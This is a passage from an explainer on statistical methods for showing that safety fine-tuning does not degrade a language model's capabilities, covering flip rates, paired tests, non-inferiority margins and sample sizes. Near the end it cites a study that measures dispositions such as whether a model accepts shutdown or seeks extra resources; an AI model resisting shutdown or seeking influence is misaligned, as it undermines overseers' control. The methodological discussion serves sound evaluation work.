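The remedy for prediction noise is to measure the parent against itself. Testers run the parent twice, with the same questions, prompts and settings as in the main comparison, and count the flips between the two runs. They then subtract:

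excess flip rate = flip rate (parent and tuned model) − flip rate (parent and parent)

If the parent model's answers differ between two runs on 15% of questions, and differ from the tuned model's on 18%, the excess is only 3 points. To find out whether the safety content caused that excess, testers would also have to compare the parent with a matched control.

The excess can miss real losses, however. Suppose the parent has an even chance of getting a question right. Two runs of the parent will disagree on it half the time. If the tuned model can never answer it, the parent and the tuned model will also disagree half the time, so the excess is zero even though the tuned model has completely lost the ability to answer. Every disagreement between the two models is then a loss, so testers should report losses and gains separately. If possible, they should also run both models several times to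 estimate how often each one gets a given question right. In *Beyond the Mean*, testing with a single answer per question missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed. The paper recommends at least three answers per question.

#### A study with carefully worded conclusions

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of this check. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 models to predict whether they could solve a problem or should pass it to a stronger model. Although this isn't safety training, they also had to show that the new behavior hadn't damaged the models' existing abilities.

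The researchers tested two model sizes, each trained in two ways, on 490 mathematics problems and 722 coding problems. This gave 4,848 comparisons between a trained model and its parent on a single problem. They labeled a problem as solvable for a model if at least one of the model's five attempts succeeded. After training, an average of 4.5% of the labels had changed.

To estimate how many labels would have changed without training, Yang and colleagues had the parent model attempt every problem 32 times and calculated how often two random sets of five attempts would lead to different labels. This happened 5.4% of the time, so the trained models differed from their parents no more than two tests of the same parent would have differed from each other.

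A model can become much less reliable at a problem without its label changing. If its chance of solving the problem falls from 90% to 50%, it still has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and so keeping the label. But overall accuracy averaged 101% of the parent models' level, which makes a widespread fall of that kind unlikely.

The researchers also directly compared the success rates of the parent and the trained model on every problem, using 32 attempts by each. With thousands of comparisons, some large differences will appear by luck, so they corrected for the number of tests. After this correction, 32 of the 4,848 comparisons still showed a change, all in coding.

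The test could miss some losses on individual problems, so this result doesn't show that 99.3% of abilities were unchanged. A problem that the parent solved in 16 of 32 attempts would count as changed only if the trained model solved it in two or fewer. Yang and colleagues say that capability was preserved "within the resolution of our evaluation", and they warn that failing to find a change on a problem doesn't prove that the success rates are equal. They also say they could have missed an overall effect as large as about 2 to 3 points of excess label changes.

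### When flips matter for capability retention

A flip shows that the result on a question changed, but not that the model lost a capability. Dutta and colleagues distinguish measures of capability, such as accuracy, from measures of distance, such as the flip rate. They also found that compressed models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers in MT-Bench conversations. Distance is a sensible way to judge a compressed model because it is supposed to behave like the original. But developers want a safety-tuned model to behave differently from its parent in some ways, so a high flip rate isn't a failure in itself.

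How much the flips matter depends on what the benchmark measures. If the questions are interchangeable tests of one skill, such as adding large numbers, a model that loses 90 correct answers and gains 90 others is probably about as good at addition as before. If each question tests a separate fact, the model no longer gives 90 facts when asked, and the gains don't make up for them.

The losses may also be concentrated in one subject. For example, RMU barely changed Llama's overall MMLU score, but the losses were concentrated in computer security. Grouping the lost questions by subject would reveal this without further testing.

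A low flip rate is reassuring only about the questions tested, and some of them give less reassurance than others. The 210 questions that both models got wrong can't show a loss, because the parent model already failed them. A very hard benchmark can therefore give a low flip rate even after fine-tuning has seriously damaged the model.

To find out which flips reflect lost ability, testers can rerun both models on the questions that the parent got right and the tuned model got wrong. The parent has to be rerun too because some of its right answers were lucky. Where the tuned model still does worse, testers can read its replies to separate wrong answers from refusals and unreadable ones. The best evidence of a lost capability is the set of questions that the parent repeatedly answers correctly and the tuned model repeatedly answers incorrectly.

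## How much evidence a claim of no degradation needs

A claim that safety fine-tuning caused no degradation needs data that rule out every loss large enough to matter. Finding no statistically significant loss is not enough, because almost any loss will fail to reach significance on a small enough test. Ruling out the losses that matter usually takes many more questions.

Most published comparisons neither find a loss nor rule one out. Of the 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models that Singh collected, about 23% showed a detectable difference, and only 7% were precise enough to exclude a difference of more than 2 points in either direction. Eleven comparisons were in both groups, because a detectable difference can be smaller than 2 points. The other 71% were in neither, partly because many covered a single MMLU subject with few questions.

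### The standard error of a paired comparison

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if testers drew a different set of questions of the same kind. In a paired comparison, testers can give each question a 1 if the tuned model lost it, −1 if it gained it, and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these numbers is the loss, and their spread depends almost entirely on the flips:

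standard error = √[(flip rate − loss²) ÷ questions] ≈ √(flip rate ÷ questions)

For the two models that both score 70% on 1,000 questions, with 90 losses and 90 gains, the standard error is √(0.18 ÷ 1,000), or 1.34 points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from a 2.2-point loss to a 2.2-point gain, so the data can't exclude a 2-point loss even though the scores are equal.

Testers who had only the two overall scores would have to treat them as results from separate samples. The standard error would then be √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or 2.05 points, and they would need 2.3 times as many questions to match the precision of a paired comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparison for this reason. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question cancels that shared difficulty.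 Miller calls the improvement "free" because the testers have already run both models and only need to keep the individual results.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but some benchmarks include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Treating the questions as independent had overstated the evidence about ninefold. In such cases testers should treat each passage and its questions as one unit.

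Testers can also gain precision without new questions by having both models answer each question several times and comparing their success rates. Suppose two runs of the parent disagree on 15% of questions, and the parent and the tuned model disagree on 18%. If the tuned model's answers vary as much as the parent's, random variation between runs accounts for 15 of those 18 points. With five answers per question, that part falls to 3 points, so the 18% in the formula becomes 6% and the testers need only a third as many questions. Miller advises against removing the variation by making the model less random, because that changes the behavior the testers are measuring.

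### Testing for a loss

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to detect degradation, the one-sided McNemar test. Testers set aside the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and count the losses and gains among the rest. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of losses under that assumption. If it is below a chosen threshold, usually 5%, the testers conclude that the model got worse.

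The Amazon researchers tried this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after compressing the memory it keeps of the text so far. Of 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, 1,241 were answered correctly only by the original model and 1,042 only by the compressed version. If compression had no overall effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and we would expect about 1,142 losses among these 2,283 questions, with a standard deviation of 24. The actual count was more than four standard deviations higher (p = 0.000017), so the drop in score was clearly real, though it was only 0.79 percentage points. An unpaired comparison would have put the drop at 1.8 standard errors from zero instead of 4.2.

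Another compressed version of the same model had nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% compared with 9.0%, but its 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains showed no sign of a decline.

A 30-problem test can confirm a collapse in capability but miss a moderate loss. In the Safety Tax experiment, s1.1-32B solved 12 of the 30 AIME24 problems before SafeChain training and 9 afterwards. The strongest possible evidence from those scores is three losses and no gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, three changed answers would all be losses 12.5% of the time, so this ten-point drop can't reach significance, whichever problems changed. DirectRefusal training took the same model from 12 problems to 4, and that drop is significant whichever problems changed, with a p-value of at most 4%.

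### Margins, non-inferiority and equivalence

To rule out a loss, testers first have to say how large a loss they mean. This is the margin, the largest loss that will still count as no meaningful degradation, and they need to fix it before they see the results. A non-inferiority test then starts from the opposite assumption to McNemar's, that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the testers check whether the data contradict it. With a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model, the tuned model passes if:

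measured loss + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left-hand side is the upper end of the 90% interval. Medical researchers use the same test to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an established one.

An equivalence test also requires the lower end of the interval to stay within the margin, so it rules out a large gain as well as a large loss. Statisticians often call it TOST, for "two one-sided tests". The table applies all three tests with a 2-point margin. The first two rows show the tied models and the compressed Llama model, and the last two show invented examples.

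| Measured loss | 90% interval | Loss detected? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 to 2.2 | No | No | No |
| 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2.2 to 3.8 | Yes | No | No |
| −3 (a gain) | −3.8 to −2.2 | No | Yes | No |

An equivalence test makes sense for a compressed model, which should behave like the original. For safety fine-tuning, a non-inferiority test is usually better, because a model that improves at mathematics hasn't lost capability. A large unexplained gain is still worth checking, since it may come from a change in answer format.

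### How many questions the tests need

Even if the tuned model is as good as its parent, its measured capability loss will vary around zero, and an unlucky set of questions can make it fail the test. Testers usually want such a model to have at least an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power.

The model passes if its measured loss is below the margin minus 1.645 standard errors. When the true loss is zero, the measured loss stays below 0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. The test therefore has 80% power when:

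margin = (1.645 + 0.842) × standard error

Replacing the standard error with √(flip rate ÷ questions) and solving for the number of questions gives:

questions = 6.18 × flip rate ÷ margin²

With a 20% flip rate and a 2-point margin, this is 6.18 × 0.20 ÷ 0.02², or about 3,090 questions.

The equivalence test needs more questions because a model whose ability hasn't changed can fail it by chance, by scoring either too low or too high. To keep the total risk of failure at 20%, testers can allow only 10% in each direction, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the factor from 6.18 to about 8.56. The same example then needs about 4,280 questions.

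Singh gives tables of question counts for the equivalence test at 80% power but calculates them with the factor of 6.18, which is correct for a non-inferiority test. With that many questions, an unchanged model has a 20% chance of failing on each side of the equivalence test, so the real power is 60%. For MMLU, with a flip rate of 14% and a 2-point margin, Singh's figure is 2,164 questions, but an equivalence test needs about 3,000. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a review for medical researchers, also gives the smaller factor for equivalence tests.

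The next table gives the number of questions for 80% power, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Margin | Non-inferiority, 10% flips | Equivalence, 10% flips | Non-inferiority, 20% flips | Equivalence, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,180 | 8,560 | 12,370 | 17,130 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 2,140 | 3,090 | 4,280 |
| 3 points | 690 | 950 | 1,370 | 1,900 |
| 5 points | 250 | 340 | 490 | 690 |

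Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. These figures are minimums because they assume no true loss. If the model has really lost 1 point and the margin is 2 points, the true loss is only 1 point from the margin, and the requirement at 20% flips rises from 3,090 questions to about 12,400.

Testers rarely know the flip rate in advance and can't guess it from how hard a benchmark is. Among Singh's compressed models, the median flip rate was 4.8% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU, although GPQA is the harder test. Safety fine-tuning may cause more flips than compression, so a pilot run on a few hundred questions is a better guide than either figure.

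Kübler and colleagues suggest saving compute by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They had the Llama model answer each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro ten times, and the result was the same every time for 5,604 of them. Nearly 90% of the flips caused by compressing the model's memory were on the remaining questions. Dropping the stable questions works for compression, which mostly affects answers that already varied between runs. It is riskier for safety fine-tuning, because the dropped questions include all those that the parent reliably gets right, and a new failure on one of those is the clearest sign of a lost ability.

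### A published score worked through

After Huang and colleagues trained DeepSeek32B on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 55.56% to 54.55%, which is a drop from 110 to 108 correct answers out of 198. A reader would naturally take this to mean no degradation.

If 20% of the questions flipped, the standard error is 3.2 points and the 90% interval runs from a gain of 4.2 points to a loss of 6.2, so we can't rule out a 6-point loss. If 5% flipped, which is close to the median for compressed models on GPQA, the interval would extend to a loss of 3.6 points. Even if the two lost questions were the only flips, we could not rule out a loss of 2 points.

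With 198 questions and a 20% flip rate, the margin must be about 8 points for an unchanged model to have an 80% chance of passing. On AIME24's 30 problems, the interval extends 13 points either way, so a model could match its parent's score despite a serious loss of capability. Huang and colleagues also used MATH500. Pooling their three benchmarks would give 728 questions and narrow the interval to 2.7 points either way, which is still too wide for a 2-point margin.

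This doesn't affect the paper's main finding, because a 31-point fall is far outside any of these intervals. But it weakens the evidence that the SafeChain data suited DeepSeek32B better than it suited s1.1-32B, which lost 7.1 points on GPQA. At a 20% flip rate, the two models' intervals overlap widely.

### What developers report

Developers of compressed models often claim that nothing important was lost. Singh audited 16 such claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None included a threshold, set in advance, for how large a loss would count as negligible. Ten were made only in words, such as "negligible", and six included a figure measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model retained. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim, so outsiders could not run a paired test. Five came with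 too little information for any numerical check.

For the other 11 claims, Singh applied a 2-point margin and estimated the flip rates from similar models. Ten of the 11 evaluations had enough questions, even with the factor of 8.56. The paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method, used 1,838 questions but needed an estimated 2,010. Most of these developers could therefore have made a properly supported claim with almost no extra work, by writing down a margin beforehand and publishing a file of results. Safety researchers who rely on a few hundred questions would also have to run more tests.

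#### Errors that more questions won't fix

A standard error measures chance variation and does not account for grading mistakes, which can be large. When Singh loosened the rule for extracting answers, one model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The stricter rule had rejected 617 of the 1,000 answers because it did not accept a dollar sign before the number, and 336 of those answers were correct. If safety fine-tuning only made a model write "$18" instead of "18" more often, its score under the stricter rule could fall by up to 33 points, with a tiny p-value.

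Kübler and colleagues had a similar problem with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose score fell from 57% to 18%. The drop was much smaller when they ran the same model in different software, so they suspected a bug in the original program. In both cases, reading a few dozen of the newly wrong answers would have revealed the problem faster than any statistical test.

### Claims about several benchmarks

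To claim that a model lost nothing on any of six benchmarks, a developer needs it to pass the non-inferiority test on all six, not just on average. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a model that is really worse on one benchmark has only a 5% chance of passing that one. But requiring all six passes makes an unchanged model more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Raising that to 80% takes about 1.9 times as many questions on each benchmark.

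Testing for losses works the other way round. With 20 benchmarks and a 5% threshold, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of showing at least one "significant" loss. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, deals with this by using Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. Applied to the published MMLU scores of nine well-known models, the correction left three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking indistinguishable from chance, even with 14,042 questions. (The individual answers weren't public, and a paired test might have separated more of them.)

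Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real losses harder to detect, which benefits a developer who wants to report no loss. "No significant loss after correction" is therefore even weaker evidence that the model kept its capabilities than "no significant loss" without correction.

Pooling all the questions into one test can hide a loss confined to one benchmark. Kübler and colleagues tested a mildly compressed Llama model whose pooled score fell by 0.11 points, with a p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, 17 of its answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. A second test, which looks for the most significant drop on any single benchmark and corrects for the number of benchmarks, gave a p-value of 0.014. That may exaggerate the evidence, because some of the 21 flips are probably the same question counted two or three times. The suite's 1,192 GPQA questions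 are the sum of three nested sets of 198, 448 and 546.

### Claims about a training method

Everything so far concerns one trained model. One training run is enough if a developer plans to release that model. But a researcher who claims that a safety method preserves capabilities is also making a claim about models that nobody has trained yet, and a single run gives only one observation of the method's effect.

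Two fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings can give quite different results, because the random seed changes details such as the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on ordinary instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap comes from randomness in the answers rather than the training. These are also safety scores, and capability scores may not vary as much.

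For capability, the closest evidence comes from compression. Singh compressed four models with two methods, using five random samples of text to calibrate each. On MMLU, the variation between samples, taken from whichever method varied more, was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. In five of eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the sample, so a researcher who ran each method once could have reported either one as better.

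For the average loss over several runs, the standard error is roughly:

√(variance between runs ÷ runs + flip rate ÷ questions)

Suppose scores vary across runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 10% of MMLU's 14,042 questions flip. The questions contribute 0.27 points to the standard error. The total standard error is 1.04 points with one run and 0.52 with five. Doubling the number of questions would hardly change either total, so a researcher with a large benchmark should use any remaining compute for more runs.

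With so few runs, the estimate of the variation between them is uncertain, so a multiplier of 1.645 is too small; for five runs it should be about 2.13. If their losses were 0.4, 1.9, −0.3, 1.1 and 0.9 points, the average would be 0.8 and the upper limit about 1.6, ignoring the small uncertainty from the questions. The method would pass if the margin were 2 points, although one of its five models lost almost that much. When the baseline is a matched control, the control needs several runs too, because its score also depends on the seed.

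### Who should set the margin, and how

Whether two results count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models on how well they predict text. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the paper's error measure, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language, by up to 4.8 points, but their scores in the two languages counted as equivalent because the margin was 10 points. A developer who picks the margin after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the model passes.

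*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fixed its margin beforehand at 5 points, on 635 paired items. One model passed, and another would have needed a margin of 12. A third comparison would have needed 7, and the paper describes it as near-parity instead of widening the margin to call it a match.

In medicine, where researchers have argued about margins for much longer, *Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends using the smallest difference that matters clinically, as judged by expert clinicians and patients. The equivalent for a language model is to ask the people who will use it how many extra wrong answers per thousand they would accept in return for the added safety. A hospital and a video game maker would probably give different answers. The margin can also differ between benchmarks, since a 2-point loss is more serious where the parent model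 scores close to 100% or close to chance.

*Through the looking glass*, another medical guide, combines past data with judgment to set the margin. In drug trials, researchers estimate how much the established treatment helps, then decide how much of that benefit the new one must keep. Safety researchers could do the same with the parent model's gain from its last expensive stage of training. For example, s1.1-32B gained 22.6 points in average accuracy from reasoning training. A developer who wants to keep at least 90% of that gain would set the margin at about 2.3 points.

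A weaker approach is to base the margin on measurement noise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. This is reasonable for ratings of single translations, but a loss smaller than the usual disagreement between raters can still matter when it affects millions of answers. The paper also reports results for margins of 5 and 7, so readers can see how much the choice of margin affects the results.

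Developers shouldn't set the margin alone, because they benefit from a wide one while their users bear the loss. An outside evaluator or a group of major customers could propose it, and the developer could publish it before training begins. If they can't agree on a margin, the developer should at least publish the 90% interval so that readers can compare its upper end with their own margin.

The margin should also be measured from a fixed baseline. If a model goes through five rounds of safety training and each round is allowed to lower its score by up to 2 points relative to the round before, it can pass every test and end up almost 10 points worse. Comparing the model with the original parent after every round prevents this.

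### Checking the test itself

A model can also pass because the test is too insensitive to detect degradation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, addresses this by calibrating the test first, as laboratories check a scale against known weights before trusting it. The study measures dispositions, such as whether a model accepts being shut down, but the design would also work for capabilities.

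The first check, a null test, compared two sets of answers from each version of a model. Across the 40 versions, the average difference on questions about self-interest was 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero for two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

The second is a positive control, a change that the test should detect. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 subtly harmful medical answers and another, as a matched control, on correct answers to the same questions. The copy trained on correct answers declined to seek extra resources or influence in 96.6% of its answers, compared with 84.5% for the copy trained on harmful ones.

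When the test found no change, Kaplan calculated how large a change it could have missed. One model, trained on data that were three-quarters harmful, was within 3 points of its control with reasoning switched on but scored 30 points below it with reasoning off. A tight bound on the missed change applies only to the settings tested, so a developer whose users can turn reasoning off needs to test capability retention both ways.

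Kaplan used 5 points as a reference for a negligible change but says this wasn't fixed before the measurements. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), an earlier study with the same approach, set its limit in advance at 0.3 points on a rating scale. It also registered predictions for two versions of a model known to be damaged. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but the predicted sizes were off by about a factor of two.

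In tests of capability retention, a compressed copy of the parent model would be a positive control that is easy to make. The 4-bit version of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model that Kübler and colleagues tested lost 1.73 points, with a flip rate of 12.6%. That loss was clearly detectable on their 25,282 questions. On a suite of 728 questions like the one in the Safety Tax experiment, the same loss would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and testers would miss it more often than not.
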